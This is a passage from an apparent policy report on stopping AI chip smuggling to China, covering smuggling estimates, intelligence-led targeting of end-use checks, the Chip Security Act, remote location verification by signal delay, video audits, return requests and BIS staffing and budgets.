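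| Shipping records | A company | Seller, buyer, route, declared contents | Falsely described goods |
| Company registers | A company | Directors, shareholders, shared addresses | Owners hiding behind nominees |
| Payments | A company | Who really paid for the servers | Money moved through uncooperative banks |
| Intercepted communications | A company, sometimes a building | Plans, names, delivery dates | Anything said in person or well encrypted |
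| Human sources | A company or a building | What is in a warehouse and who comes for it | The truth, if the source is lying or mistaken |
| Satellite images | A building | Construction, cooling equipment, power lines | The chips inside and who uses them |

Customs totals are public and easy to search. A shipment between two countries should appear twice, as an export from one and an import into the other. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared the two records for servers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

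Large-scale smuggling would produce a gap like this. Selling restricted chips is legal in China, so an importer has little reason to deceive Chinese customs, while a smuggler has good reason to hide the shipment from Malaysian customs. But honest trade can also produce a gap. Chinese customs may record a server made in Malaysia as a Malaysian import even if it came through Hong Kong, and goods that only pass through a free trade zone may not appear in Malaysia's export figures. Some of the servers may also contain no restricted chips. The figures are a good reason to look harder at Malaysia, but they don't identify individual companies there.

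Records of individual shipments do name companies. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China from 2023 to 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one AI server. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents explicitly mention, so it would have missed shipments whose documents disguised the goods.

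Others mislabel their shipments. In October 2026, Malaysia intercepted a $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips that was declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). That shipment was worth almost as much as all 50 that C4ADS found, and an analyst searching the customs records for servers would have missed it.

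Ownership records can help officials decide which buyers to check more closely. C4ADS traced Megaspeed's ownership and found a network of people who "may have ties" to China. Such searches are often inconclusive because a register lists the legal owner, who may be holding the shares for someone else.

Payments can reveal information about a buyer that a company register doesn't show. If a company with two employees pays $50 million for servers, an analyst can ask where the money came from. Chung (2025), in *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement With Intelligence*, notes that the Treasury Department's financial intelligence office already tracks suspicious money flows, and argues that BIS could use this information as an early warning when it reviews licenses. Buyers often pay at least part of the price before delivery, so the warning could come before the servers leave the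 factory.

Intercepted messages and informants can be the most precise sources. For instance, someone at the logistics firm in the Super Micro case could presumably have given investigators the address where workers were repacking servers. But an agency has to know whose messages to collect or whom to recruit, and it can find those names in trade and ownership records.

Satellite images work best for checking a buyer's claims. If a company orders a thousand servers for a new data center and the images show an empty lot, BIS has a reason to refuse the license or visit the company. The images do little to help find servers in storage, because a warehouse full of AI servers looks like any other warehouse from above.

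AI models can also be evidence. In November 2026, researchers found traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, in Chinese AI models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). Such traces can link a type of chip to the company that made a model, but they don't establish where the chips are. A Chinese company could have rented them abroad, which US rules generally allowed until that month.

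### How many chips reach China

The most detailed public estimate of AI chip smuggling into China is in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. H100-equivalents measure computing speed, so one B200 counts as more than two H100s. The central estimate would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China.

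Epoch combined two estimates. One starts from public allegations in indictments and the press, which cover 12 cases and about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch lowered this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and raised it because most smuggling probably goes unnoticed. This estimate came to 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

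The main uncertainty is what share of smuggling has been discovered. Epoch assumes between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, though one of its notes gives the upper limit as 60%. A share of 10% would mean multiplying the confirmed cases by 10, while a share of 80% would mean multiplying them by only 1.25. Nobody has measured this share for chips, so Epoch partly relied on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

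Epoch based its other estimate on the market inside China. It multiplied the likely number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This gave a median of 700,000 and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The two estimates are fairly close and are based on mostly different evidence. Five of the 12 smuggling cases also appear in Epoch's list of sales in China, but those five account for only about 9,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents. With ranges this wide, though, the estimates would probably have overlapped anyway.

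| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

The older estimates come from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS considered the data patchy and probably unreliable. ChinaTalk based its figure on CNAS's, and Epoch borrowed parts of CNAS's method, so the similarity of the three estimates is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were fully independent.

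BIS cannot use any of the three estimates to judge how well its checks work, because smuggling could double or halve from one year to the next and still fall within a range this wide. The US government may know more. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses the hope that the government secretly keeps a credible estimate of its own.

### Few cases, many routes

Two of Epoch's 12 cases make up almost 90% of the total alleged volume. Epoch attributes about 141,000 H100-equivalents to the Super Micro case and 111,000 to Megaspeed. The Megaspeed figure comes from comparing the company's imports with the chips counted at its sites, which an inspector could also do. According to press reports that Epoch quotes, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, and Nvidia's staff cataloged about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch treats the remaining 50,000 as possibly diverted,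 but some may have been in storage or at sites Nvidia did not visit.

Epoch also assumed in April that Megaspeed was not involved in the Super Micro case. The latest indictment in that case links Megaspeed to it, so Epoch may have counted some chips twice.

Other evidence suggests a larger number of organized groups. *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites press reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks, each with deals worth more than $100 million. On a smaller scale, C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for about $30,000 each, through companies with no obvious credentials.

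BIS has very different access to the three countries that C4ADS identified on these routes. India has a resident export control officer, while Malaysia and Vietnam depend on the one in Singapore. Since November 2026, almost every buyer of advanced chips in five countries has needed a license, but Vietnam and India are not among the five. If the new rule makes Malaysia harder to use as a route, those two are obvious places for intelligence agencies to watch.

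### How intelligence reaches BIS now

BIS already gets intelligence, but not systematically. Chung, a former US intelligence officer, describes one-off reports that arrive by email, by phone or in binders of reading material, often after a violation. BIS has an Information Triage Unit that reviews information on foreign buyers, including classified reports, but Chung calls such resources scarce and underused. When investigators build a case against a company, they bring in intelligence staff, who leave when the case is over.

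The people who choose end-use checks have less access to this information than the investigators do. Some new specialists lack clearance for certain systems, and the May 2026 audit found no written procedure for passing on names obtained through intelligence. Analysts who do receive such a name have no rule for ranking it against suspicious shipments identified through other sources.

BIS also has too few of the secure rooms and special networks that staff need to read classified reports. Chung proposes starting with about ten people on loan from agencies such as the CIA and the NSA, in secure space borrowed from the Director of National Intelligence. By comparison, BIS had only eight specialists choosing checks when the auditors interviewed them. Chung argues that the agencies could arrange this by written agreement, without a new law or budget. That is probably true of a trial, though the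 ten people would have to give up other work that their agencies consider important.

Intelligence agencies won't collect much on chips unless they are told it is a priority. The White House and the Director of National Intelligence keep a classified list of priorities, and Chung wants export enforcement placed high on it. Close cooperation between intelligence and enforcement has precedents. CSIS cites declassified CIA documents showing that intelligence agencies were deeply involved in enforcing export controls during the Cold War, and Chung points to the Treasury, which built up its own intelligence work against terrorist financing after the September 11, 2001, attacks.

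### Evidence that BIS can't show

Suppose the NSA intercepts a message in which a broker arranges to move 40 servers out of a warehouse in Penang. BIS now has an address, but its officer needs Malaysian help to get inside. The Malaysian authorities may ask why this warehouse matters. If the officer tells them, the broker might hear of it and change phones, and the United States might have to admit that it intercepts communications in a friendly country. If the officer refuses, the authorities have only an American official's word that the warehouse is worth inspecting.

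Using intelligence in court is similarly difficult because a defendant in the United States can generally see the prosecution's evidence. The Classified Information Procedures Act lets a judge approve a summary in place of classified material, but an agency may still prefer to lose a case rather than risk exposing a source.

BIS can often avoid both problems by using secret intelligence only as a lead. Once an analyst knows which company to examine, export declarations or a false address may be enough to justify a check without citing the intelligence. If the check finds an empty warehouse, BIS has evidence it can show to anyone. An intelligence agency can also write a version of its report that leaves out how it got the information. Chung suggests sharing such versions with exporters and allies, such as lists of names that shell companies tend to use.

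BIS can add a company to the Entity List without publishing the underlying evidence, so it has more freedom when it restricts a company than when it prosecutes one. It can therefore use intelligence to cut off a company's supplies quickly, but outsiders can't judge whether the evidence was sound.

### What good leads are worth: an invented example

The following numbers are made up to show how targeting works. Suppose a country has 200 sites with advanced AI chips, 10 of them are diverting chips, and BIS can make 20 visits a year. If BIS picks the sites at random, it will on average reach

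20 × 10/200 = 1 diverting site.

In about one year out of three, it will reach none.

Now suppose intelligence agencies flag 25 sites as suspicious. They are right about 6 of the 10 diverting sites and wrong about 19 of the 190 honest ones. If BIS makes all 20 visits among the flagged sites, it will on average reach

20 × 6/25 = 4.8 diverting sites.

That is almost five times as many for the same travel budget, even though three-quarters of the flagged companies are honest. The result depends heavily on how good the leads are, as the table shows.

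| Diverting sites flagged (of 10) | Honest sites flagged (of 190) | Diverting sites reached in 20 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 19 | 4.8 |
| 6 | 38 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 19 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 19 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 114 | 1.0 |

In the last two rows, intelligence agencies flag diverting and honest sites at the same rate, so their leads are no better than chance.

The example may overstate the benefit of intelligence because it assumes that BIS now chooses sites at random. BIS doesn't, and its specialists' own searches may already lead inspectors to more than one diverting site in 20 visits, though nobody knows how many more. Inspectors may also miss diversion at the sites they reach. If they recognize it only half the time, they would detect it at an average of 2.4 sites rather than 4.8.

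The example probably understates the benefit in another respect, because it treats all diverting sites as equal. If diversion is generally as concentrated as it is in Epoch's 12 cases, finding the largest smuggler matters more than finding the next five. Large operations also involve more people, payments and messages, so intelligence agencies are more likely to notice them. BIS could get some of this benefit without secret information by visiting the largest new buyers.

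### Why some visits should stay random

If BIS visits only flagged sites, it will never reach the four diverting sites that intelligence missed. It won't know it missed them, so its results will look excellent. A smuggler who avoids being flagged can continue indefinitely.

Suppose BIS makes 16 visits to flagged sites and picks the other four at random from the 175 unflagged ones. It will now reach on average

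16 × 6/25 + 4 × 4/175 ≈ 3.9 diverting sites,

which is about 0.9 fewer than before. This is a real cost, and the random visits do little to make up for it directly. They would uncover an unflagged diverter only about once in 11 years.

Random visits are useful mainly because they let BIS test its intelligence over time. If even one or two turn up diversion, the intelligence is probably missing a lot. Random visits also mean that no company can be sure it won't be checked. BIS can reduce travel by combining trips, so that an officer who flies to Penang for a flagged site also visits a randomly chosen one nearby. Once officers have been to all 25 flagged sites, which would take a little over a year and a half at 16 a year, random visits take little time away from intelligence-led ones unless new leads have come in.

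### Wrong leads

An end-use check is a fairly mild consequence for the 19 honest companies in the example, though they would have reason to complain. It takes an afternoon, and a favorable result may help with a company's next order. The harm is greater if BIS acts on a lead without a visit. Chung would like BIS to keep adding companies with connections to the Chinese government to the Unverified List, based on intelligence. If BIS listed every flagged company in the example, it would make trade harder for 19 honest companies as well as the six dishonest ones.

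Where diversion is rare, a smaller share of the flagged sites are diverting chips. If only two of the 200 sites were diverting and the intelligence were equally good, the agencies would flag about 21 sites, of which on average one would be diverting. BIS should therefore use a lead to decide where to send an inspector and wait for better evidence before it restricts anyone. Acting on a lead alone makes sense when servers are about to leave and a visit would come too late, but BIS could then hold the shipment for a few weeks instead of listing the buyer.

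Relying on informants has risks. A data center company could accuse a competitor of smuggling to hurt its business, and BIS would have trouble checking the accusation without revealing who made it.

### Routes that move

Leads based on customs totals are always somewhat out of date. If BIS doubles its checks in Malaysia, smugglers can respond by setting up a company in Vietnam within weeks, while the trade figures that would expose the new route may take months to appear. The gap that Juniewicz found covers 2024 and 2025, but the analysis came out in September 2026.

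Leads about people stay useful longer, because a broker who moves from Johor to Hanoi often keeps the same customers in China, bank or freight company. An agency that follows the broker will therefore learn about the new route early, whereas the company in Hanoi would look new in export records alone. This is an argument for giving intelligence agencies a larger role. Chung also suggests that analysts play the role of smugglers and work out where they would go next.

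Forcing smugglers to move has some value even if nobody catches them. They have to find a new front company, a new warehouse and people they can trust, and some shipments will be late or lost. But Epoch puts resale prices for chips in China at up to twice the manufacturer's price, a profit large enough that many smugglers can afford to move.

### The diplomatic cost

If a host government such as Malaysia's or Indonesia's came to believe that export control officers were collecting intelligence, it could refuse their visits altogether. Checks in countries without a resident officer already depend on the host government's goodwill. BIS can lower this risk by using intelligence to help decide where officers go, while limiting what they collect there to what an ordinary inspection requires.

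Intelligence channels can also make cooperation easier. Chung argues that some governments share more through their intelligence services than in public, where they might face political or economic retaliation. Malaysia, which trades heavily with China, might prefer to pass on a name quietly rather than announce a joint operation with BIS. The bill for fiscal year 2027 would have the Director of National Intelligence work with Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand to improve cooperation with partners in the region.

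American companies may object too. They give BIS confidential information about customers and products, and may give less if they think spy agencies will read it. The United States also has a long-standing policy against spying on foreign companies to help its own. An investigation of a data center in Johor could come close to violating that policy if it gathered details an American competitor would want. Chung recommends keeping what companies tell BIS separate from intelligence work and letting inspectors general check that it stays separate. But this would keep intelligence analysts from seeing a company's doubts about a customer, which are exactly what they would want to know.

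### Leads that nobody can follow up

More leads help only if BIS has staff to follow them up. CSIS's *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security*, written in late 2022, found that BIS analysts were identifying more suspicious companies than the staff could inspect. CSIS recommended $25 million a year for better technology and analysts. It also recommended 48 more enforcement positions, because better analysis would produce still more places to visit.

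The fewer sites BIS can visit, the more it matters which ones it chooses. In the invented example, it would not need intelligence to choose if it could visit all 200. Intelligence improves the choice only if it helps BIS rank the candidates. If the agencies merely add names to a list that is already too long, a specialist will spend more time sorting and may pick no better than before.

Timing is harder to solve, even with a good lead. An intercepted message might give BIS three days' notice that servers are about to leave a warehouse. The officer in Singapore could perhaps reach Johor in time, but a team from Washington that needs weeks to arrange a trip to São Paulo would arrive too late.

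BIS can act on some leads without a visit. It can refuse a pending license, ask the manufacturer to hold the next delivery or ask local customs officers to open a container. These steps don't depend on where BIS has officers, so they may be the quickest benefit of better intelligence in a country like Brazil. They work best before the chips arrive, because checking on the chips after that still requires a visit.

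## Remote location checks and outside auditors

Once an AI chip has arrived at a data center abroad, BIS usually has to send someone to confirm that it is still there. Some proposals would get this information from the chip itself, a live camera or a private auditor instead, leaving less work for export control officers. The Chip Security Act is the proposal closest to becoming law.

### What the Chip Security Act requires

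The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026, which gives Commerce up to a year after the act becomes law to impose the requirement. The mechanism must, "to the maximum extent practicable", make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

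Periodic audits at the buyer's site, company attestations, and location signals from the chips would all count as the mechanism, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), so it does not have to be inside the chip. The act's effect therefore depends heavily on what Commerce chooses. Location signals could give BIS new information about chips in Johor or São Paulo, but an attestation would add much less because a company that diverts chips can also sign a false statement.

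The original bill of May 2025 also required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server makers are not currently responsible for what a reseller does with their chips unless they know the reseller intends to divert them. A reporting duty would give these companies more reason to watch what happens to the chips after the sale.

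Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, lead the bill in the House, and Senator Tom Cotton sponsors the Senate version, according to the advocacy group FDD Action (2026). The committee voted 42–0 for the bill in March, according to *UNANIMOUS*, published by Huizenga's office. The vote came a week after prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges.

Lawmakers then attached the act to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The House's final text, released on December 8, 2026, includes it along with two other chip bills. Shepardson and Freifeld reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026) that the House could vote that week. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had already agreed to include the three bills, according to *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang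 hearing* (The Business Times, 2026). As of December 9, the act was close to passing but not yet law.

The final text may differ from the March version. In June, Huizenga proposed an amendment under which Commerce would first assess, in consultation with the public, which mechanisms work (US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*).

### Supporters, Nvidia and other critics

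Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, is among the supporters of remote location checks. He told AI Frontiers, for its article *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after they leave the United States.

Opponents worry about surveillance, and some compare the act to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in government backdoor. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the act, replies that companies would keep the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That should reassure honest operators, but BIS would then depend on companies to report problems with their own customers.

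The evidence on whether Nvidia supports location checks is mixed. In 2025 Nvidia led a successful lobbying effort, with White House support, to remove another chip measure from the defense bill, according to The Business Times. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that Foster said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster wants the bill to pass and has nothing in writing from the company. Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account, but it announced its own location checks later that month.

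Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale. This argument is less convincing now that Nvidia's software covers a large number of chips. The article also objects that a chip's location does not show who is using it, which is correct but applies to physical inspection too.

Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, thinks the act is too weak because it calls for "periodic" audits rather than random or very short-notice ones, and because its deadlines are longer than those in the 2025 version. The Super Micro case supports the point about notice, since the replicas were allegedly ready before the inspectors came.

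The Chinese government objects to all three chip bills. In July it called them a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

### How signal delay limits distance

A chip can help prove where it is by replying to a trusted server, called a landmark, at a known location. The landmark sends the chip a random number to sign, as in the cryptographic identity check that an inspector can run on site, and records how long the signed reply takes. Because no signal travels faster than light, the reply time limits how far the chip can be from the landmark.

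Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the signal spent at most half that time on its way to the chip, so the distance in kilometers is at most

200 × *t*/2 = 100*t*.

A 4-millisecond round trip therefore means the chip is within 400 kilometers. It is probably much closer, because cables seldom run straight, network equipment adds delay, and the chip needs time to sign the number.

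Suppose the landmark is in Singapore. The nearest part of China, the southern tip of Hainan, is almost 2,000 kilometers away, so a reply from there would take nearly 20 milliseconds. A chip that replies in 4 milliseconds is therefore not in China, but it could be anywhere within 400 kilometers of the landmark. That circle covers about 500,000 square kilometers, including Singapore, Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra, so the reply does not establish which country or building the chip is in. Additional landmarks narrow the area, because the chip has to be inside every landmark's circle.

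A slow reply is much less informative than a fast one. A chip that takes 25 milliseconds to reply could be in Hainan, or in Johor on a congested network. Because congestion varies from minute to minute, the landmark can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, which is the one least delayed by congestion.

How fast the reply has to be depends on how far the landmark is from China.

| Landmark | Approximate distance to the nearest part of China | Reply time that rules China out |
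|---|---|---|
| São Paulo | 14,000 km | Under 140 ms |
| Riyadh | 3,000 km | Under 30 ms |
| Singapore | 2,000 km | Under 20 ms |
| Hanoi | 140 km | Under 1.4 ms |

The method therefore suits Brazil, which no export control officer covers. Even a poor connection within the country should be fast enough to show that a chip has not gone to China. The method is much harder to use in northern Vietnam, because ordinary delays in network equipment could use up most of the 1.4 milliseconds.

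Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that a capable smuggler could sometimes falsify the result, so a fast reply is strong evidence but not proof.

### Why it misses chips in transit

A chip can respond to a delay check only when it has power and a network connection, which it lacks when boxed in a warehouse or an airplane. Many of the servers in the Super Micro case may never have run in Southeast Asia, so a delay check might not have caught them on the way to China.

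BIS could still learn something from chips that do not respond if it knew which chips to expect. Avellar and Grunewald recommend a central registry of serial numbers and owners, as does an earlier paper, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*. If a buyer received 800 chips in March and none had responded by June, BIS would have a reason to call the buyer. The explanation may be innocent, such as a data center still waiting for its power connection. Some operators also keep sensitive systems off the internet, and the landmark could not reach those chips without a special arrangement.

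### Nvidia's software and the cost

In that earlier paper, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank where Grunewald works, concluded that chipmakers could add delay checks relatively cheaply, using only software. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary prototype worked on Nvidia's H100 chips.

In December 2025, Nvidia announced its own software, Fleet Intelligence, which customers use to monitor their chips and which can also indicate where the chips are. It combines server telemetry with communication delays and covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is a serious trial of the technology, though Megaspeed alone reportedly imported more Nvidia processors than that.

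Nvidia's location verification software was originally optional. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require the software for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The software will verify the chips' identity and location for audits by BIS (IANS, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026). Customers do not have to pay for it (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). Nvidia gave no start date (Voltgrid News, *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*, 2026).

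The requirement could help in Malaysia, where Speedmatrix ran chips in rented data centers. But Nvidia has a conflict of interest, because it would be looking for evidence against its own customers.

Avellar and Grunewald put the cost of delay checks at under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of landmarks. Even the highest annual figure is about 2.5% of the $510 million worth of servers that allegedly went to China in a few weeks of 2025. But both estimates come from the earlier IAPS paper, written by people who proposed the idea.

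The government would pay less than the industry. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would cost the federal government about $12 million from 2026 to 2031, if Congress provides the money.

### CSET's assessment

In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, published a more skeptical assessment, *Tracking AI Chips*. It compares methods by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they are. It finds that a centralized system of delay checks, with physical inspections to follow up on leads, would be the most robust and feasible approach, ahead of video inspections, mail-in inspections and inventory software. Delay checks also become cheaper than visits as the number of chips grows.

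The report calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and expects the checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive. It also warns that they have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. One is their limited accuracy, which CSET puts at about 20 miles (32 kilometers) at best, according to Voltgrid News. Johor Bahru is closer than that to central Singapore, so BIS might not be able to tell if a chip had crossed the strait.

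CSET recommends that regulators let companies choose their own methods at first and perhaps require particular ones after a test period. A single body should be responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, even if the chip changes hands several times. At present, the manufacturer may know only the first buyer. A third party certified by BIS would run the landmarks, which would also reduce Nvidia's conflict of interest.

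Someone still has to follow up on the leads. If delay checks gave good results for 50 of Malaysia's 55 operating data centers, the officer in Singapore could focus on the other five. In Brazil, BIS would need to send agents or ask a diplomat to visit, but a specific reason for concern would make the trip easier to justify.

### Live video

A camera can provide the detail that a delay check lacks. Avellar and Grunewald describe two kinds of camera check that BIS or a private auditor could run. In one, the data center installs fixed cameras that stream live video. Each camera has a digital certificate that shows the auditor which device the video comes from, and each is in view of another camera, which would record any tampering.

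In the other version, an employee walks through the building with a camera and follows the auditor's instructions. The auditor might ask the employee to open a particular rack, read out the serial number of a chip picked at random, or hold up a code the auditor has just supplied. Unexpected requests make it harder to substitute an old recording or AI-generated video.

Auditors should choose what they inspect. During Super Micro's August 2025 audit, the off-site auditor allegedly received photos and videos of the servers, so other people controlled what that auditor saw. A live tour would have been better, but the auditor would still have needed a cryptographic identity check to rule out replicas.

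The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has used cameras for decades to monitor nuclear material, and it places them in tamper-indicating containers. But Avellar and Grunewald point out that the agency's early reliance on checking particular facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons program in the late 1980s. Similarly, a camera in a known data center cannot show what is in a warehouse that BIS does not know about.

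### Private auditors

BIS could also accredit private firms to inspect data centers on its behalf, though no such system exists yet. Avellar and Grunewald propose letting these auditors visit sites, direct video tours, trace a random sample of chips through shipping documents, and review how well exporters had screened their customers.

The main advantage of outside auditors is capacity. A firm with an office in São Paulo could reach a local data center within a day or two, and BIS would not have to create a diplomatic post or wait for the annual appropriation. The auditor could also be an engineer who knows how to test a chip, unlike most export control officers.

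The main problem with outside auditors is ensuring their independence. If the operator chooses and pays the auditor, a firm that reports too many problems may lose the next contract. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor at Company-1. BIS could reduce the risk by assigning auditors itself, sending its own agents to repeat a few randomly chosen audits, and revoking the accreditation of auditors who do careless work.

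Auditors also need to know which chips should be present. Export filings could help, but they are confidential, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS share the relevant ones through a secure system. Some exporters might object because the auditing firm could also be working for a competitor.

### Bringing a chip to the embassy

BIS could also inspect chips through random return requests. Under this proposal, BIS or an accredited auditor would draw serial numbers from the registry and tell the owners to send those chips to the nearest US embassy, consulate or Commercial Service office. The owners would have 24 to 48 hours to ship them through an established courier. Staff would check each chip and return it. A late or missing chip would trigger an investigation.

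A chip presented for inspection is very good evidence that the owner still has it, and the tight deadline makes it likely that the chip was already in the country. The calculation for a sample of 60 applies here too. The United States has an embassy in most countries, so the method could work where BIS has no officer.

Avellar and Grunewald argue that the burden of returning chips would be small because data centers already replace faulty ones. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a site with 50,000 chips would replace about 225 a year, and 60 return requests would increase the work by roughly a quarter. But a site with 5,000 chips would replace only 22 or 23, so the same 60 requests would almost quadruple the work. BIS could ask smaller operators for fewer chips, but would then be more likely to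 miss diversion. It could also lend replacements, as the paper suggests.

The embassy would need a secure room, a standard procedure and staff who can recognize a replica or a copied serial number. These requirements would be demanding for a trade officer who has never handled a server, so Avellar and Grunewald would begin in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

### What each method needs from the host country

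The ratings for effectiveness and access in this table are Avellar and Grunewald's own judgments.

| Method | Main cost | Effectiveness | Access to the site | Needed from the host country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay check | Landmark servers | High | Not invasive | Permission to run landmarks and let the signals through |
| Fixed cameras | Equipment and someone to watch | Medium | Relatively invasive, only for setup | Permission to send video abroad |
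| Guided video tour | Auditor's and employee's time | Medium | Relatively invasive | Permission to send video abroad |
| Visit by a private auditor | Fees and travel | High | Invasive | No ban on private inspections for BIS |
| Return request | Couriers, embassy staff, interrupted service | High | Relatively invasive | No ban on handing over chips |

Return requests are rated as highly as delay checks here, whereas CSET ranks mail-in inspections below delay checks. Both papers favor delay checks as the routine method. These checks are cheap enough to repeat daily and do not require anyone to enter the building. Avellar and Grunewald would run them continuously, occasionally add video, and save visits for high-risk exports or suspicious results.

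BIS could make these methods a condition of licenses for new sales to the five countries in the November 2026 rule, though the methods give BIS no new legal powers abroad. For chips that arrived earlier without a license, BIS would need the owner's agreement or an update from Nvidia.

Host governments would probably object least to delay checks, because no foreign official enters a building and the landmarks can be placed in rented space. Video could conflict with local privacy law or with the operator's promises to customers. A private auditor normally enters under a contract with the company, so the host government may have no reason to get involved. In mainland China, however, the ban on foreign inspections without the ministry's consent might cover an auditor working for BIS.

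Return requests work best when the embassy is in the same country as the chip. If a Malaysian operator had to send a chip to the export control officer in Singapore, it would need a Malaysian export permit, which it might not get within 48 hours.

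## The plan to station more officers abroad

Even with remote checks and outside auditors, someone would still have to follow up suspicious results in person. BIS wants its own staff to do much of this work. Its fiscal year 2027 budget request would raise the number of enforcement officials stationed abroad to 65.

### Eleven, 12, 25 and 65

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists 11 export control officer positions in nine cities on its website. Its *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request*, from mid-2025, lists 12 officers in ten cities. The tenth city is Ottawa, where the website lists an export control analyst, so the two counts probably describe the same staff.

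In June 2025, Kessler told a House subcommittee that the funding BIS wanted would increase the number of officers abroad from 12 to 30, according to Axios. In July 2026, he said the next budget would raise the number of "enforcement officials stationed overseas" from 25 to 65. The law firm Sheppard Mullin, in *More Guards, No Guides* (2026), describes all of these officials as export control officers.

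The figure of 25 most likely counts funded positions rather than people already at work. In the same testimony, Kessler gave the size of the enforcement unit as 299 positions, which is a count of budgeted jobs. BIS's website listed only eleven officers that month, and Commerce had advertised posts in six other cities between March and May. One new officer in each of those cities and the analyst in Ottawa would bring the total to 18, so at least seven of the 25 positions have no known location. None of the six cities is in a country covered by the November 2026 license rule.

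Some members of Congress want to set a minimum number of officers by law. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democrat, introduced a bill in July 2025 that would require at least 20, as Export Compliance Daily's *House Bill Would Add Export Control Officers at BIS* (2025) reports. The bill has sponsors from both parties. In June 2026 she proposed a minimum of 30 in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* (2026). Neither proposal appears to have become law.

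### The money

| | 2024 enacted | 2026 requested | 2026 enacted | 2027 requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole bureau | $191 million | $303 million | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement | $86 million | $192 million | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 247 | 473 | 299 | 669 |
| Officials abroad | 12 (June 2025) | 30 | 25 | 65 |

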